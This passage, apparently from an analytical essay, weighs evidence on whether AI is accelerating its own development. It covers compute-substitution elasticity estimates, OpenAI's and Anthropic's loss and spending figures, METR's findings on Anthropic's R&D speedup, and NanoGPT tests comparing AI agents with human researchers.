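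Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the basic version of their analysis, companies shifted strongly towards computing when it became cheaper relative to researchers, and σ was about 2.6. In a second version, they measured computing by how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford, and σ was about zero. Four companies over a decade provide little data, and the two versions put σ at opposite ends of the table.

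The disagreement is partly about how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of experiments they can run on the same computers. Both inputs then grow, and the full ratio of 1.4 applies again. If experiments have to be near the size of the latest model, each one takes more computing power as the models grow.

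Eth and Davidson give a reason to think that the need for large experiments doesn't strictly limit algorithmic progress. The biggest training runs grew about as fast as companies' total computing power, so the number of such runs a company could do barely rose, yet algorithms kept improving. AI researchers might also choose better experiments, stop failures sooner and find ideas by reasoning alone. But nobody has tested whether these improvements can keep up with a thousandfold increase in labour, and applying a past value of σ to so large an increase would be a guess that could err in either direction.

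### OpenAI's falling loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released an unusually direct record of its progress, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that comes next. The test text is OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training.

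GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to each correct piece of text rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 percent. These gains look modest, which again shows that the apparent size of an improvement depends on the scale used to measure it.

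*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent pace, a company starting from 0.76 would get there in about five or six months.

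The sevenfold figure measures speed, and only on one scale. Some of the text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where that floor is. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective computing (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) removes 15 percent of the loss above the floor. If the floor is 0.5, reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 600 times as much effective computing. If it is 0.6, the same reduction takes about 12,000 times as much. Near the floor, progress measured by effective computing could therefore be accelerating even while loss falls more slowly.

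The data also don't include how much research or computing went into each model, so no one can work out returns from them. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computers, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of research progress at once. A company that stores up two years of gains and applies them within two months will seem to speed up twelvefold, even if its researchers work no faster.

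According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Toby Ord has suggested that the bend might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but raises another concern, that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. He also points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models became much more capable in that time, but mainly through training after pretraining, which pretraining loss does not measure. The sudden fall in that loss in 2026 may therefore overstate how much total progress accelerated.

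According to OpenAI's post, people sometimes miss simple ideas for years, so an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, like the one in mathematics. Such a jump in the supply of ideas would not show whether the next one would be larger or smaller.

### Anthropic's algorithms and computers

Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 differed by only 0.002 in loss but scored 127 and 149.

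Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more computing, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes the later training stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). This is evidence that capability can rise quickly without ever larger training runs, which makes an explosion driven by software more plausible. But the returns to research depend on how much research each algorithmic gain required, which can't be inferred from the size of a training run.

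Research can need many computers even if its training runs are small. McCandlish still calls computing an important foundation of AI development. Spending figures measure the inputs to that development. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

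A single training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million, assuming chips that perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. That is less than 1 percent of what Anthropic would spend in a year at its latest rate. The rest pays for serving customers, failed and repeated runs, and the experiments that produced the algorithms. So we can't tell from the size of Anthropic's training runs whether cleverness has been replacing experiments or coming from them.

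### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

METR came closer to observing the feedback loop when it assessed Anthropic. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its capability index, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It saw no significant bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

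*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, so progress on vaguer work could be slower.

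A pseudonymous blogger offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. Perhaps Anthropic simply began large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's in late 2025. AI coding assistants were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup. The blogger's explanation fits the public data well, but METR's confidence that AI assistance matters comes partly from evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't easily choose between the two accounts.

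If METR is right, effective research labour has risen by more than the pace of progress. When λ is 0.6, doubling the pace takes about 3.2 times as much labour, even if ideas have not become harder to find. That is compatible with what researchers report about their own productivity. METR (2026) cites self-reported gains of around fourfold in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model and around twofold in METR's own survey, and advises great caution with both. At the same λ, a fourfold gain in labour would multiply the pace by about 2.3.

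The doubled pace doesn't determine the returns ratio, because it measures speed and METR's explanation for it concerns inputs. Suppose AI later takes over all the research, computing power stays fixed and software efficiency then rises tenfold. With λ still at 0.6, percentage growth would end up about 1.5 times as fast as when AI took over if the ratio were 1.4, and a little over half as fast if it were 0.7. Either result is compatible with the doubling in 2026, when people still did part of the work and computing power was still growing.

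### How good are AI researchers?

Experiments on AI agents give some evidence about returns to spending on AI research, though only at one moment. METR used the NanoGPT contest to compare the cost of the same improvement when made by people and by AI agents. People needed about 16 hours for each 1 percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

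Six AI models then started from an already fast version, each with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. At the human rate, $10,000 should buy a gain of about 4 percent. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

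METR had noticed in earlier tests that agents often beat people on small budgets but fall behind on large ones. Returns to spending therefore seem to diminish faster for AI agents than for people. In the NanoGPT test, the best agents were better value than people only for budgets up to about $3,300. If that limit rises quickly as models improve, the supply of AI research could grow much faster than the number of computers. A single test can't show how quickly the limit is rising, or whether the next 1 percent gain will cost people more than the last.
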